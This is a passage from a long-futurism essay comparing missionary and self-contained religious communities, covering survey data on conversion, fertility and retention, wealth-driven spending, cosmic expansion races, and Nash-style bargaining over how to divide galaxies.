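The two groups at the top also spend the most time preaching. But most evangelicals, whose leaders speak of a duty to reach every person on Earth, chose the second statement. Some of them may have been thinking of other churches rather than other religions. Pew asked a follow-up question in 2008 and found that 52 percent of American Christians thought at least some non-Christian faiths could lead to eternal life. The question is also less suited to Hindus and Jews, many of whom do not see religion mainly as a way to get to heaven, so their answers are little evidence of whether they consider their own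 teaching true.

Between 2008 and 2012, Pew interviewed more than 38,000 Muslims in 39 countries and territories, and asked most of them whether Islam alone leads to eternal life in heaven and whether Muslims have a duty to convert others. In most countries, at least half said that only Islam leads to heaven. The share was above nine in ten in Egypt and Jordan but only about three in ten in Kazakhstan. Around nine in ten Muslims in Egypt and Jordan also said that Muslims have a duty to convert others, but only a minority said so in much of Central Asia and the Balkans. Muslims in all these countries share the same Quran, so scripture alone cannot explain the difference. Decades of official atheism in the Soviet Union, Albania and Yugoslavia probably contributed to it.

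People can also believe in one true faith without believing in a duty to convert, or the reverse. The Druze keep their religion closed, and a Christian may think that other faiths can save people and still want to tell everyone about Jesus. Some believers who accept a duty to share their faith are still reluctant to seek converts. In a survey of practicing American Christians for a 2019 report by the polling firm Barna, at least 95 percent in every generation said that being a witness for Jesus was part of their faith. Yet 47 percent of the millennials among them agreed at least somewhat that it is wrong to share one's beliefs with someone of another faith in the hope of converting them. Perhaps they think they can be witnesses simply by living a good life.

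### Concern for strangers

A universal mission concerns people outside the community, so one might expect its supporters to be unusually even in how much they care about friends and strangers. Economists have measured this evenness, which Enke (2023) calls universalism in *Moral Boundaries*. In the main test, people divide $100 between, say, a friend and a stranger, or a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. They assume that both recipients are equally rich, and they can't keep any of the money. Someone who splits it equally is a full universalist, and the more someone favors the closer person, the more particularist they are.

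The test measures how steeply people's altruism falls with social distance, regardless of how generous they are overall, so a miser and a saint can have the same score. Enke reports that hypothetical money works about as well as real money. In one experiment, people took the test with hypothetical money and with real money a week apart, and their answers matched as closely as those of people who took it with real money twice. People's real donations also vary in how much they depend on distance. On an American website where donors choose which school projects to fund, people in some districts give as readily to distant schools as to local ones, while in others donations fall steeply with distance. Districts where donations fall less with distance also tend to look more universalist in questionnaires about moral values, with a correlation of 0.53.

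Religious people score as less universalist on average in the United States, in Western Europe and in a global sample, and age and religiosity are usually the two strongest correlates of the score. But the test does not measure whether their ideals are communal. A nurse who divides the money equally may have no wish to change what anyone believes, while a missionary may give $90 to a sister and $10 to a stranger and then spend forty years preaching in the stranger's country. The test also leaves recipients free to spend the money as they like, whereas a missionary offers them what the missionary thinks is best.

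The test is also weak evidence about how people would divide far more than their friends could use. Suppose some valley people would give their own valley $90 of every $100, but it can never use more than one star. If they had to divide 10²² stars, they would keep one and could give all the rest to strangers. Full universalists who divided the stars equally would keep half for their valley, which could use only one. A steep slope therefore matters a great deal when resources are scarce, but hardly at all once the people closest to the giver have all they can use.

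### Support for going to space

Missionary believers in the United States support space exploration less than might be expected if they already wanted to carry their message to other worlds. The political scientist Joshua Ambrosius compared religious groups in his 2015 study *Separation of Church and Space*, using the General Social Survey and three Pew surveys. He found that evangelical Protestants, about a quarter of the population, knew less about space exploration than the public as a whole and were less interested in it and less supportive. Jews, followers of Eastern religions and people with no religion were more favorable.

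These evangelicals were judging a government program that employs astronauts and builds telescopes, not the settlement of galaxies, and some may have wanted lower taxes or distrusted scientists. They also know of no one in space to convert. In a 2021 Pew survey, about two thirds of Americans guessed that intelligent life exists on other planets, but only about half of those who called religion very important did. Those who expect Jesus to return soon may see little point in a program that will take centuries. Their lack of enthusiasm fits the view that missionaries go where people are, and they would probably want a church on Mars if their grandchildren moved there.

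### Do small budgets only reflect scarcity?

Most Christians spend far more money and time on their own practice than on foreign missions, with exceptions such as the Jehovah's Witnesses. But this may reflect what is most urgent now rather than what believers would want if they had far more. A poor family, for example, buys food before donating Bibles, and a congregation repairs a leaking roof before funding missions.

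Suppose one family spends the first $30,000 of its income on itself, the next $2,000 on its own church, and everything beyond that on missions. Another family always gives missions a thousandth of its income. If each earns $32,050, the first gives missions $50 and the second gives $32, a difference a researcher would hardly notice. If each earned a billion dollars, the first would give nearly all of it and the second would give a million. Researchers can't tell from today's totals which family most believers resemble. To begin to find out, they would have to compare what people at different levels of wealth give.

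Scarcity explains less about where missionaries go. Christianity Today reports that sending a missionary to Europe costs ten times as much as sending one to Asia. A church that was short of money and wanted as many people as possible to hear the gospel would choose Asia, yet more missionaries go to Europe. There are also enough missionaries already, since a quarter of them would meet Mott's standard. Greater wealth might pay for more language lessons and radio stations, but it would not persuade Pakistan to repeal its blasphemy laws or change the minds of missionaries who would rather work in Europe.

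The objection is also stronger for some believers than for others. Africa now has more Christians than any other continent, and many of them have little to spare after food and school fees. Poverty is a weaker excuse for Christians in North America and Western Europe, who could double what they give to missions and hardly notice. They have not done so, which suggests that missions matter less to most of them than their creeds imply, though many may assume that someone else is paying.

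Scarcity also distorts spending at home. Churches spend 82 percent of their money on local pastoral work partly because pastors need salaries and buildings need heating. If those needs have a satiation point, as the Amish case suggests, a much richer church would have money left over, and the present ratio would be a poor guide to how it would spend the surplus. Even if people divided cosmic resources as Christians now divide their incomes, missions would receive a thousandth of them, or 10¹⁹ stars in about 20 million galaxies. That is a thousand times what the heralds would need to keep one preacher for every million people.

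## Which ideals gain ground as populations and wealth grow

Christians now give about a thousandth of their income to foreign missions, but the people who divide cosmic resources may hold different beliefs and will probably be much richer. Müller thought that missionary religions would outlast the others, while the economist Robin Hanson expects closed communities like the Amish to take over the world.

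### Winning converts

In his 1873 lecture, Müller argued that a religion stays alive only while its followers feel a duty to convince others. He therefore predicted that the future would belong to one of the three religions he classed as missionary.

Müller put the number of Zoroastrians at 100,000 and thought they would probably die out within another century. He expected the Jews to survive but not to increase. Alfred Lyall, a British official in India, objected that more people there became Hindus each year than joined all the other religions combined, as hill peoples adopted Hindu customs and formed new castes. Müller answered that Hindus admitted such people without going out to persuade them, though he conceded that "dead" had been too strong a word.

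The Parsis have survived longer than Müller forecast. Indian censuses counted about 85,000 of them in 1881, 115,000 in 1941 and 57,000 in 2011, the last completed census. Their population grew for decades although they did not seek converts, then halved, largely because Parsi women now have only about one child each. Müller put the number of Jews at 3 million, probably less than half the true figure, and there are now 14.8 million.

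The best recent test for the larger religions is Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020*, which combines more than 2,700 censuses and surveys. The last column compares the religion adults under 55 grew up in with the one they have now.

| Group | Müller's class | People in 2020 | Change since 2010 | Share of world in 2020 | Change in share, in points | Leavers per joiner |
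|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | Missionary | 2.3 billion | +122 million | 28.8% | −1.8 | 3.1 |
| Muslims | Missionary | 2.0 billion | +347 million | 25.6% | +1.8 | Below 1 |
| Buddhists | Missionary | 324 million | −19 million | 4.1% | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hindus | Non-missionary | 1.2 billion | +126 million | 14.9% | About 0 | Above 1 |
| Jews | Non-missionary | 14.8 million | +1 million | 0.2% | About 0 | |
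| No religion | | 1.9 billion | +270 million | 24.2% | +0.9 | 0.3 |

Müller's three missionary religions together fell from 59.3 to 58.5 percent of the world's people. The two non-missionary ones held steady at about 15 percent. Buddhism, which Müller ranked first in numbers, was the only one of the five to shrink. (Estimates in his day often counted most Chinese people as Buddhists, whereas Pew classes 90 percent of them as having no religion.)

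Islam is the only missionary religion that gained ground, mainly through births. Muslims are young on average and have large families, and few people convert to Islam or leave it. Christians also had more births than deaths, but about three people left Christianity for each one who joined, and most of those who left now have no religion. Müller said that it was difficult to convert a Muslim, harder to convert a Buddhist and, he hoped, nearly impossible to convert a Christian. That order is now nearly reversed if leaving for no religion counts as conversion.

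Müller hoped that converts would make more converts, but this works only if a religion gains more people than it loses. If three people left for each one who joined, a religion without more births than deaths would shrink, even if many of its members preached.

A single decade may be too short a test. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 1 percent of the world's Christians in the early 1900s and has 31 percent now. Most people there followed traditional religions until about 1950, so births alone could not have produced that increase. Müller left such religions out of his classification because they had no scriptures, but they fit his theory better than any he included. Missionaries seem to do best where people don't already have a large organized religion, and few such places remain on Earth.

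Pew's figures cover whole religions, so they cannot show whether communal or universal ideals are growing within them. A Christian who stops believing, for example, may give up both a home congregation and a mission to the world.

### Having more children

In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson attributes falling fertility partly to a world elite culture that honors careers more than parenthood and spreads its norms through mass media. He calculates that seven billion people would take roughly 1,600 years to die out if the population halved every two generations, but he thinks natural selection will probably act before then. Many traditional groups have large families but lose their young people to the culture around them, so the groups that multiply will be those that also keep that culture out. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he expects one or more Amish-like cultures to outbreed everyone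 else. He adds in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* that several centuries of economic decline will come first, starting in about 40 years.

Hanson does not welcome this outcome. He would like people from the dominant culture to found high-fertility subcultures of their own, but doubts that their neighbors would tolerate the necessary experiments with marriage and parenting.

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann, in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), makes a similar case for religious people in general. He predicts that rich countries will become more religious and conservative in the long run, without mass conversions, because believers have more children. The strongest version of his case is about fundamentalists. In a summary of the book, BRIN, a British source of religious statistics, quotes him as arguing that they "are on course to take over the world through demography."

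Religion has declined in the United States since then, and Kaufmann answered his critics in MercatorNet's *It still looks like the religious will inherit the earth*. He weighs how fast people give up religion against the extra children that believers have, which for regular churchgoers in the United States is about half a child per woman. He accepts that people are leaving fast enough to outweigh those births for now, but he thinks the half-hearted will leave first and the committed believers who remain will be harder to lose. In Scandinavia and France, he says, the share without religion seems to have leveled off at around half.

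#### How many children have to stay

A group with large families can still shrink if too many of the children leave. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, state the condition exactly. Let *F* be the average number of daughters per woman in the group, and *p* the share of them who keep their parents' way of life. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if

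*p* × *F* > 1.

With equal numbers of sons and daughters, and no deaths in childhood, a group whose women have *n* children must therefore keep a share of at least 2/*n*:

| Group | Children per woman | Share who must stay |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel | 6.5 | 31% |
| Amish | 6.1 | 33% |
| Latter-day Saints in the United States, 2015 | 3.4 | 59% |
| Muslims in Europe, 2010s | 2.6 | 77% |
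| Druze in Israel | 2.02 | 99% |

The Amish keep about 85 percent of their children, far more than they need to avoid shrinking. The Druze have almost no margin. Any group with fewer than two children per woman will shrink even if every child stays.

Converts do not necessarily keep a group from shrinking if it retains too few of its own children to replace itself. Arenberg and colleagues imagine a high-fertility culture in which women have 1.2 daughters each, 80 percent of whom stay in it. Other women have a third of a daughter on average, and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility culture. The whole population shrinks by about 1.3 percent a generation, even though children resemble their parents quite closely and the high-fertility culture attracts outsiders.

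Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue that the world's population is unlikely to level off because people from large families tend to have large families too. Arenberg and colleagues reply that high-fertility groups are also having fewer children. They studied 48 mostly poorer countries, home to nearly 45 percent of the world's people, and found that fertility had fallen in all but two. In India, they divided women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and found that fertility had fallen in every group. Among American women born between the 1940s and the 1970s, fertility fell by about a fifth for both religious and nonreligious women.

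New lifestyles may also keep offsetting selection for large families. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reviews a model in which people who want large families always predominate eventually if children copy their parents faithfully. In that model, low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing lifestyles that favor small families. People have done so for two centuries, but nobody knows whether they will continue.

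#### How Kaufmann's forecasts turned out

*Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* (Juniewicz 2022) found that most of the groups Kaufmann had singled out fell short of his expectations. Fertility and members' loyalty had both declined among American evangelicals, Hispanic Catholics and Latter-day Saints. The sociologist Rodney Stark had thought the Latter-day Saints might grow by 30 percent a decade and reach 63 million by 2080. They grew by 18 percent between 2010 and 2020. At that rate they would reach 46 million by 2080, and even that may be too high, because the number of children added to the church's rolls fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic reduced it further.

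Another of Kaufmann's examples was Quiverfull, a movement of American Protestants who reject birth control. It had tens of thousands of members in 2010. Juniewicz calculates that if it doubled every 18 years while the rest of the country stayed the same size, it would still be less than 1 percent of the population in 2100.

The clearest exceptions are ultra-Orthodox Jews (Haredim) and the Amish, along with two churches related to the Amish. The fertility rate of Haredi women in Israel has stayed at about 6.5 children per woman for a decade, even as more of these women took jobs and the share of Haredim who use the internet rose from 28 to 49 percent. Scarce farmland may slow the growth of the Amish, but it is less of a constraint on the Haredim, most of whom prefer big cities and apartment buildings.

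France is the best evidence against Kaufmann's long-run view. French people began having smaller families in the 18th century, probably because many of them had become less religious. Believers have had more children than nonbelievers ever since, yet France is still one of the least religious countries in Europe. Kaufmann could answer that the number of committed believers there has only now stopped falling. But if that took more than two centuries, believers' higher birth rates make up for the loss of faith very slowly.

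Religion may still gain worldwide because of regional differences in population growth, which Kaufmann's book mostly passed over. Sub-Saharan Africa, where most people are devout Christians or Muslims, has the world's fastest-growing population, while the populations of China, Japan and South Korea, where many people have no religion, are shrinking. This could increase the number of people with universal missions as well as those with communal ideals. The size of the increase depends on whether Africans keep having large families as they become richer, and Juniewicz is very uncertain about that.

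#### Would a majority still want so little?

Together the Haredim and the Amish-like churches have about 2.5 million members, or one person in 3,000. If they kept doubling every 20 years, they would need about 230 years to reach today's world population. Juniewicz points out that if AI transforms the world within a decade or two, children born now will have little influence on what happens. Likewise, if people decide this century how to divide the cosmos, the fertile communities will still be tiny minorities then.

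If the division comes later, a fertile community may want different things by the time it has become a majority. It will have to provide the defense, roads and courts that it could leave to its neighbors when it was small. It may also want more say in how others live. Surveys in Israel show that the more religious Jews are, the more they want religion to shape public life, for example by keeping buses off the roads on the Sabbath. A community that wants quiet streets can live in its own neighborhood while it is a minority, but once it is a majority it can pass a law for the whole country. Growth through births therefore favors communities that began with communal ideals, but they may not keep those ideals as they grow.

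### Having more than enough

Births take centuries to change who holds which ideal, but wealth could change how the same people spend within one lifetime. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue as follows:

1. People have some wants that they can soon satisfy, and others that take far more resources to satisfy.
2. As people grow richer, another unit of resources adds less and less to the first kind.
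3. With advanced AI, the people who decide how to use the cosmos could be millions or billions of times richer than we are.
4. They will therefore spend most of their resources on whatever they are slowest to tire of, even if they care about it only weakly.

Consider a believer who values both the practice of the faith at home and a mission with no upper limit. Suppose that *p* units spent on practice and *m* units on the mission are worth

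1000 · ln(*p*) + *m*.

Once the believer has spent *p* units on practice, one more unit of practice is worth 1000/*p*, while one more unit of mission is always worth 1. The believer will therefore spend everything on practice until *p* reaches 1,000 and everything after that on the mission. A believer with a budget of 1,000 units spends it as someone who cares only about home would, but one with a billion units spends 99.9999 percent on the mission.

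Two other believers would behave differently. One always gives the mission 2 percent. The other has the same values but considers the mission complete once it has received 10,000 units.

| Budget | Mission without limit | Always 2% | Mission complete at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 99.9999% | 2% | 0.001% |

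The first and third believers are indistinguishable up to 11,000 units, but at a billion units the shares their missions receive differ by a factor of 100,000. The third believer spends the surplus on practice because the value of practice is logarithmic and keeps rising. The valley people's practice has a satiation point, so they would give the surplus away.

Believers who care less about the mission still start spending on it, but only once they are wealthier. If a unit of mission were worth a millionth as much, the first believer would spend the first billion units on practice instead of the first thousand. If a unit is a few hundred dollars, that covers any fortune on Earth, but it is a trivial amount to someone who owns a galaxy.

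#### What rich people do now

If the argument is right, today's richest people should already be giving away much of their income. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 percent. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, around 6 percent of that income. Within rich countries, wealthier people don't seem to give a much larger share than others, and may give a smaller one.

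This is a reason not to assume that rich believers will resemble the first column of the table. But billionaires reinvest much of the other 94 percent, and some intend to give it away later or leave it to a foundation. The estimate also covers all philanthropy by people of every belief and none, so it is weak evidence of what a devout billionaire would do for a mission.

Rich people may also have selfish wants that can never be satisfied. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention people who would consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or who would collect galaxies just to own them. Rivalry can also make wants insatiable. Two congregations that care only about their own worship will never have enough stone if each wants the larger temple.

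Wealth might also reduce the number of believers. Pew Research Center finds that people in richer societies are less religious on average by many measures, including daily prayer and belief in God. Israel and many Muslim-majority countries are exceptions to the link between development and leaving religion. Suppose growing rich led nine in ten believers to leave their faith, while the rest went from giving the mission a thousandth of their spending to giving it nearly everything. If wealth were spread equally, the mission would still receive about 100 times its earlier share of total spending.

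#### Patient savers

People who care about the distant future may also end up with more to spend. Someone who invests most of their income will own a growing share of the world's wealth, as long as others are less patient. Suppose the heralds and the valley people start with equal fortunes, and the heralds' fortune grows by 3 percent a year while the valley people spend everything they earn. After 500 years, the heralds will be about 2.6 million times as rich, though no fortune has ever grown so steadily for so long. The valley people might not mind if the heralds let them keep the valley.

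Forethought stresses that patience can serve almost any purpose, including a mistaken ideology, and that it needs time to work. If people settle who owns what soon after they become able to reach the galaxies, patient people will not yet have gained an advantage.

Wealth and patience give an advantage to any ideal that can never be fully satisfied, whether or not it is missionary. A lineage that values each additional descendant who sings its hymns has such an ideal. Among supporters of missions, a small minority who want ever more believers could one day outspend all those who only want everyone to have heard the message.

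### Changing one's mind

In the cases so far, believers keep their ideals and only their numbers or budgets change. But advanced AI might also help people think far more carefully about what they believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting what would feel like millions of years. They mostly doubt that people would then come to agree about what is good.

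One reason given is that many people would not want the results. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. Believers could likewise ask an AI to reason from their scripture and never against it. Some will think this is obviously right. They will say that if God has revealed something, an AI's failure to confirm it only shows the AI's limitations.

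How people respond to an argument against their ideal depends on why they hold it. Some heralds preach because they want to do whatever is best and think preaching is best. They should welcome learning that they were mistaken, even if it is painful. Others want people to hear this particular message, and would see an argument against preaching as a temptation. Both kinds may give identical sermons, and heralds may not know which kind they are.

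Reflection could change how much believers want, even if it is never allowed to contradict scripture. An AI that knew ancient Greek and Avestan better than any scholar might settle what the Great Commission or the Gathas require, without challenging anyone's faith. Reflection might also divide people who now agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start in the same place and head in different directions will still be close together after ten meters, but perhaps not after 100 miles.

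#### Plural marriage and the year 1890

People also change their doctrines because their neighbors force them to. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example is plural marriage (one man marrying several women) among the Latter-day Saints. The church defended it as a religious principle in the 19th century, and the US government tried to stamp it out. Congress dissolved the church as a legal corporation in 1887, and the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of its property in May 1890. That September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he would submit to the law and urge members to do the same. Most members now disapprove of polygamy.

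MacAskill and Moorhouse write that Woodruff "conveniently" had a revelation, but members of the church would tell the story differently. Woodruff said God had shown him what would happen if they went on, including the loss of their temples, and a believer can hold that God gives new instructions when circumstances change. On either account, the doctrine changed after the church came under pressure.

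A communal ideal can come under outside pressure even if it needs few resources. The Latter-day Saints practiced plural marriage among themselves and did not need the rest of the country to adopt it. They had to give it up because outsiders had strong preferences about how other people lived and an army to enforce them.

Despite the pressure, some families refused to give up plural marriage and formed separate churches, where a small number of people still practice it, often in isolated towns. As with the Amish mission movement, the side that lost a dispute over doctrine ended up living elsewhere.

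If people conform partly to keep the peace and trade with their neighbors, they may stop conforming once they have no neighbors. A community that settled around a star 1,000 light years away could revive a practice its ancestors had abandoned under threat, and nobody on Earth would hear of it for 1,000 years.

### Racing for the galaxies

Once ships can reach other galaxies, the most aggressive settlers might take everything. If whoever arrives first keeps the place, those who use every resource to travel faster would claim it before those who stop to build schools and temples. After billions of years, nearly everything would belong to people or machines that care only about expansion. Hanson calls this "burning the cosmic commons" because the racers would use up whole solar systems to gain a little speed.

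The researcher Carl Shulman doubts that selection would be so strong. He imagines two civilizations that begin to expand from neighboring places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would do almost as well, because they can send out self-copying probes at nearly full speed, settle the farthest galaxies they can reach, and only then begin to create happy lives.

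A probe would need extra instructions to change course at the end, but these might add only one part in a billion to the enormous library of maps and engineering plans it would already carry. Since a probe also needs engines, fuel and shielding, Shulman supposes that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts. Light covers that distance in less than four days, so the Eudaimonians could make up for it by setting out a week earlier.

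He gives three more reasons. The accelerating expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends before a tiny handicap can grow into a large one. Computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so probes need not evolve into Locusts as animals might. Burning up a galaxy to gain speed also makes less sense as empty places run out, because there is less left to claim.

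Hanson agreed that patient settlers could keep much of the universe if they controlled a large part of the first wave, but he thought this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman assumes that it is easier to program a probe to wait than to find a patient person. Another reader asked whether settlers could defend what they had taken. If attackers have the advantage, the Eudaimonians may have to use resources they had saved for happy lives to build weapons.

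The heralds could also use Shulman's strategy. Their probes could race to the farthest galaxies, building only more probes until they arrived, and then raise a population to hear the message. The heralds would not need to become Locusts along the way.

The valley people would not try to claim other stars, so they would own almost none of the universe, however weak selection turned out to be. By their own values, they would have lost nothing, as long as those who did expand left their star alone. Expansion thus favors ideals that can use more galaxies, even if nobody gains an advantage by being ruthless.

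Error correction may also protect a faith less well than it protects a probe's instructions. A computer can carry a scripture to Andromeda without changing a letter, but people who share a text can still disagree about their faith. Zoroastrians read the same hymns and disagree about whether to accept converts. Preachers on a journey of 2.5 million years, or machines intelligent enough to replace them, could find new meanings in the text along the way. Heralds who wanted every galaxy to hear the same message might have to forbid their missionaries to think about it, so that they didn't reinterpret it.

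## How a satiable community and a universal mission would divide resources

Unless someone takes the stars first, the heralds and the valley people will have to agree on how to divide them. Their disagreement about what is good can make a deal easier, because the heralds want the ten-thousandth galaxy as much as the first, while the valley people do not want it at all.

A *moral trade* is an exchange that leaves each party with an outcome it judges morally better than no exchange. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she worries about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help poor people abroad. Each wishes the other would do more, so they agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither has changed the other's mind, but both think the deal makes the world better. Ord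 reserves the term for trades that depend on a difference in moral views. If two charities swap a car for a website redesign, that is an ordinary trade, because they could make it even if they agreed about everything.

Opponents can trade too. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to the campaign for it. They agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, a charity they both like. Similarly, if the valley people were saving for a wall and the heralds for ladders to climb it, they could agree to spend the money on something both groups value.

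### The product of the gains

Both sides will usually prefer many different deals to no deal, so they still have to choose one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out conditions that a reasonable choice should meet:

- No other deal would be better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in exactly the same position, they gain the same amount.
- If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they still choose it after someone crosses other deals off the list.

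It also should not matter what units each side uses to measure value. Nash proved that only one rule fits. For each side, take the value *u* of a deal and subtract *d*, the value of what that side gets if bargaining fails. Then choose the deal with the largest product:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

What the two sides get if bargaining fails is the *disagreement point*.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a few belongings. Bill has a book, whip, ball, bat and box, and Jack has a pen, toy, knife and hat. The product of their gains is largest if Bill hands over everything except the box and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill's belongings then rise in value from 12 to 24 by his own scores, and Jack's rise from 6 to 11 by his, so the product is 12 × 5 = 60. Nobody can say who gained more, because the two scales can't be compared. If Jack multiplied all his scores by a thousand,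 the same deal would still have the largest product. For the same reason, the heralds cannot get more stars by insisting that their cause matters a thousand times as much as the valley.

Nash assumed that both sides bargain equally well, that each knows exactly what the other wants, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The last assumption does not fit a community in a valley whose neighbors might have warships, because they could use them to harm it without its consent.

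### One star for the valley

Let *x* be the share of cosmic resources that goes to the valley people, and *k* the share at which they have enough. Their value is the smaller of *x*/*k* and 1. The heralds' value is 1 − *x*, and if the talks fail, both sides get nothing. The product is then

- (*x*/*k*) × (1 − *x*) while *x* is below *k*
- 1 − *x* once *x* is above *k*.

As long as *k* is no more than half, the product rises until *x* reaches *k* and falls after that. If the valley people need a tenth of the resources, for example, the product is 0.475 when they get 5 percent, 0.9 when they get 10 percent and 0.8 when they get 20 percent. Nash's rule therefore gives the community *k* and the mission the rest. If *k* is one star out of 10²², both sides get almost everything they want.

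A later rule, from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here the community gets *k*/(1 + *k*), which is almost exactly *k*.

The result depends much more on the shape of the community's curve. The table shows how Nash's rule would divide 10²² stars between heralds whose ideal is linear and a community with each of the three curves from the beginning.

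| Valley people's curve | Their share | Their value, of the most possible | Heralds' value, of the most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at one star | One star | 100% | All but one part in 10²² |
| Slow flattening | 2.1% | 92% | 97.9% |
| Straight line | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A community whose desire for more resources fades slowly would get about 2 × 10²⁰ stars. The heralds would therefore do better with neighbors who have a real satiation point than with neighbors who only say their tastes are modest.

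Assuming that both sides get nothing if the talks fail may also be too generous, since they might fight and the winner might take everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests dividing resources according to each side's chance of winning such a fight. Valley people with a one in a million chance would then get a millionth of everything, or 10¹⁶ stars. Nash's rule would give them only the one star they need, but they would be equally happy with either.

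Under Nash's rule, the valley people get their star as long as their chance of winning is more than about 2*k*, so even one chance in 10²¹ would be enough. But if they have no chance, the heralds gain nothing from a deal, and the valley people have to rely on the heralds' goodwill.

### Starting from equal shares

Now suppose a law first gives each side half of everything. The valley people then have all they can use, so their value is 1 before bargaining begins. Nash considered only cases in which both sides could gain, but here only the heralds could gain from more stars. The valley people could give away their surplus of 5 × 10²¹ stars or leave it empty without affecting their own practice.

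The surplus is worth something to the valley people only if the heralds can offer something other than extra stars in exchange. A community also needs separation and continuity, which the heralds might be able to provide. They could hand over a particular star that the valley people prefer, promise not to settle or broadcast nearby, or help fund a court that would punish trespassers. Near the Sun, an unsettled zone reaching 100 light years in every direction would contain about 17,000 stars. It would provide the valley people with a great deal of privacy, and the heralds would give up less than one part in 10¹⁷ of the available resources.

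We can also work out how much protection the valley people would get in exchange for their surplus. Let *t* be how complete the protection is, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the heralds would lose a share *c* of all resources by providing complete protection. If the valley people hand over their whole surplus, they gain *t*, and the heralds gain about ½ − *ct*. If *c* is no more than a quarter, the product *t* × (½ − *ct*) rises until *t* reaches 1. Under Nash's rule, the valley people would therefore get complete protection even if the heralds lost a quarter of the cosmos by providing it. The valley people would also give up every star they don't need, because keeping one would do them no good.

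### Near and far

Some trades are possible because the two sides want resources in different places. In *Stratified Utopia*, Cleo Nardo divides values into "mundane" ones, which mostly concern ordinary life near Earth, and "exotic" ones, which can make use of the most distant galaxies. Let *n* be the share of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side and *f* its share of faraway resources. In Nardo's example, the two sides value a division at

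- mundane: 100(1 − *n*) + (1 − *f*)
- exotic: *n* + 100*f*.

Each side cares a hundred times as much about one kind of resource as about the other.

| Division | Mundane value | Exotic value |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind to each side | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| All nearby resources to the mundane side, all faraway ones to the exotic side | 100 | 100 |
| The reverse | 1 | 1 |

If an equal division is the disagreement point, both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lead to the second row. Each side gains 49.5 points and ends up with 99 percent of the 101 points it would have if it owned everything.

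Nardo pictures the result as shells around Earth. In the innermost shell, people drive to school and go to parties, in a world without extreme poverty or factory farms. Farther out, people live for centuries or inside computer simulations, and the outermost matter serves purposes that nobody alive today could understand. The two sides do not quite match the valley people and the heralds. Nardo counts "bathing in the beatific vision," the direct sight of God, as exotic, but expects religious attachments to places like Mecca and the Ganges to stay on Earth, because a copy elsewhere would not be an acceptable substitute.

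Nardo thinks that something like this arrangement is about 5 percent likely, based on four premises:

| Premise | Nardo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence at the time of the division | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying the estimates, a method Nardo calls naive, gives 5 percent. One reader complained that the essay started with an attractive future and then looked for arguments that it would happen. Nardo agreed that the criticism was fair and put the chance at "maybe 5-10%", but said further thought could easily change that estimate.

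A single valley could do well under weaker conditions. It doesn't need as much influence as the heralds, since almost any bargaining power is enough under Nash's rule. Without the premise about comparable influence, the other three estimates together give a 10 percent chance that a single valley does well.

But the example fits some missions poorly. Everyone who could hear the heralds today lives on Earth, so the heralds may also care most about nearby resources. If both sides valued nearby resources at 100 and faraway ones at 1, their combined value would be 101 under any division, so one side could gain only if the other lost. Dividing the stars also can't solve the problems raised by sharing access to listeners.

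### The Milky Way for the majority

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar division in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They suppose that most people hold common-sense views and would be almost fully satisfied with a good human society, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. Both groups think this future is very close to the best possible.

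The utilitarians give up one galaxy out of about 20 billion. Since the expansion of space puts about three galaxies a year out of reach, they would lose as much by setting out four months late.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build one society whose members are both blissful and wise. The heralds and the valley people have an easier task, because they only need to agree on a border. Two linear ideals usually cannot both be satisfied so fully. Forethought pointed out in 2026 that even if two people who each owned a galaxy found a use for both galaxies that was nearly perfect by both their standards, trade would only double what each had before.

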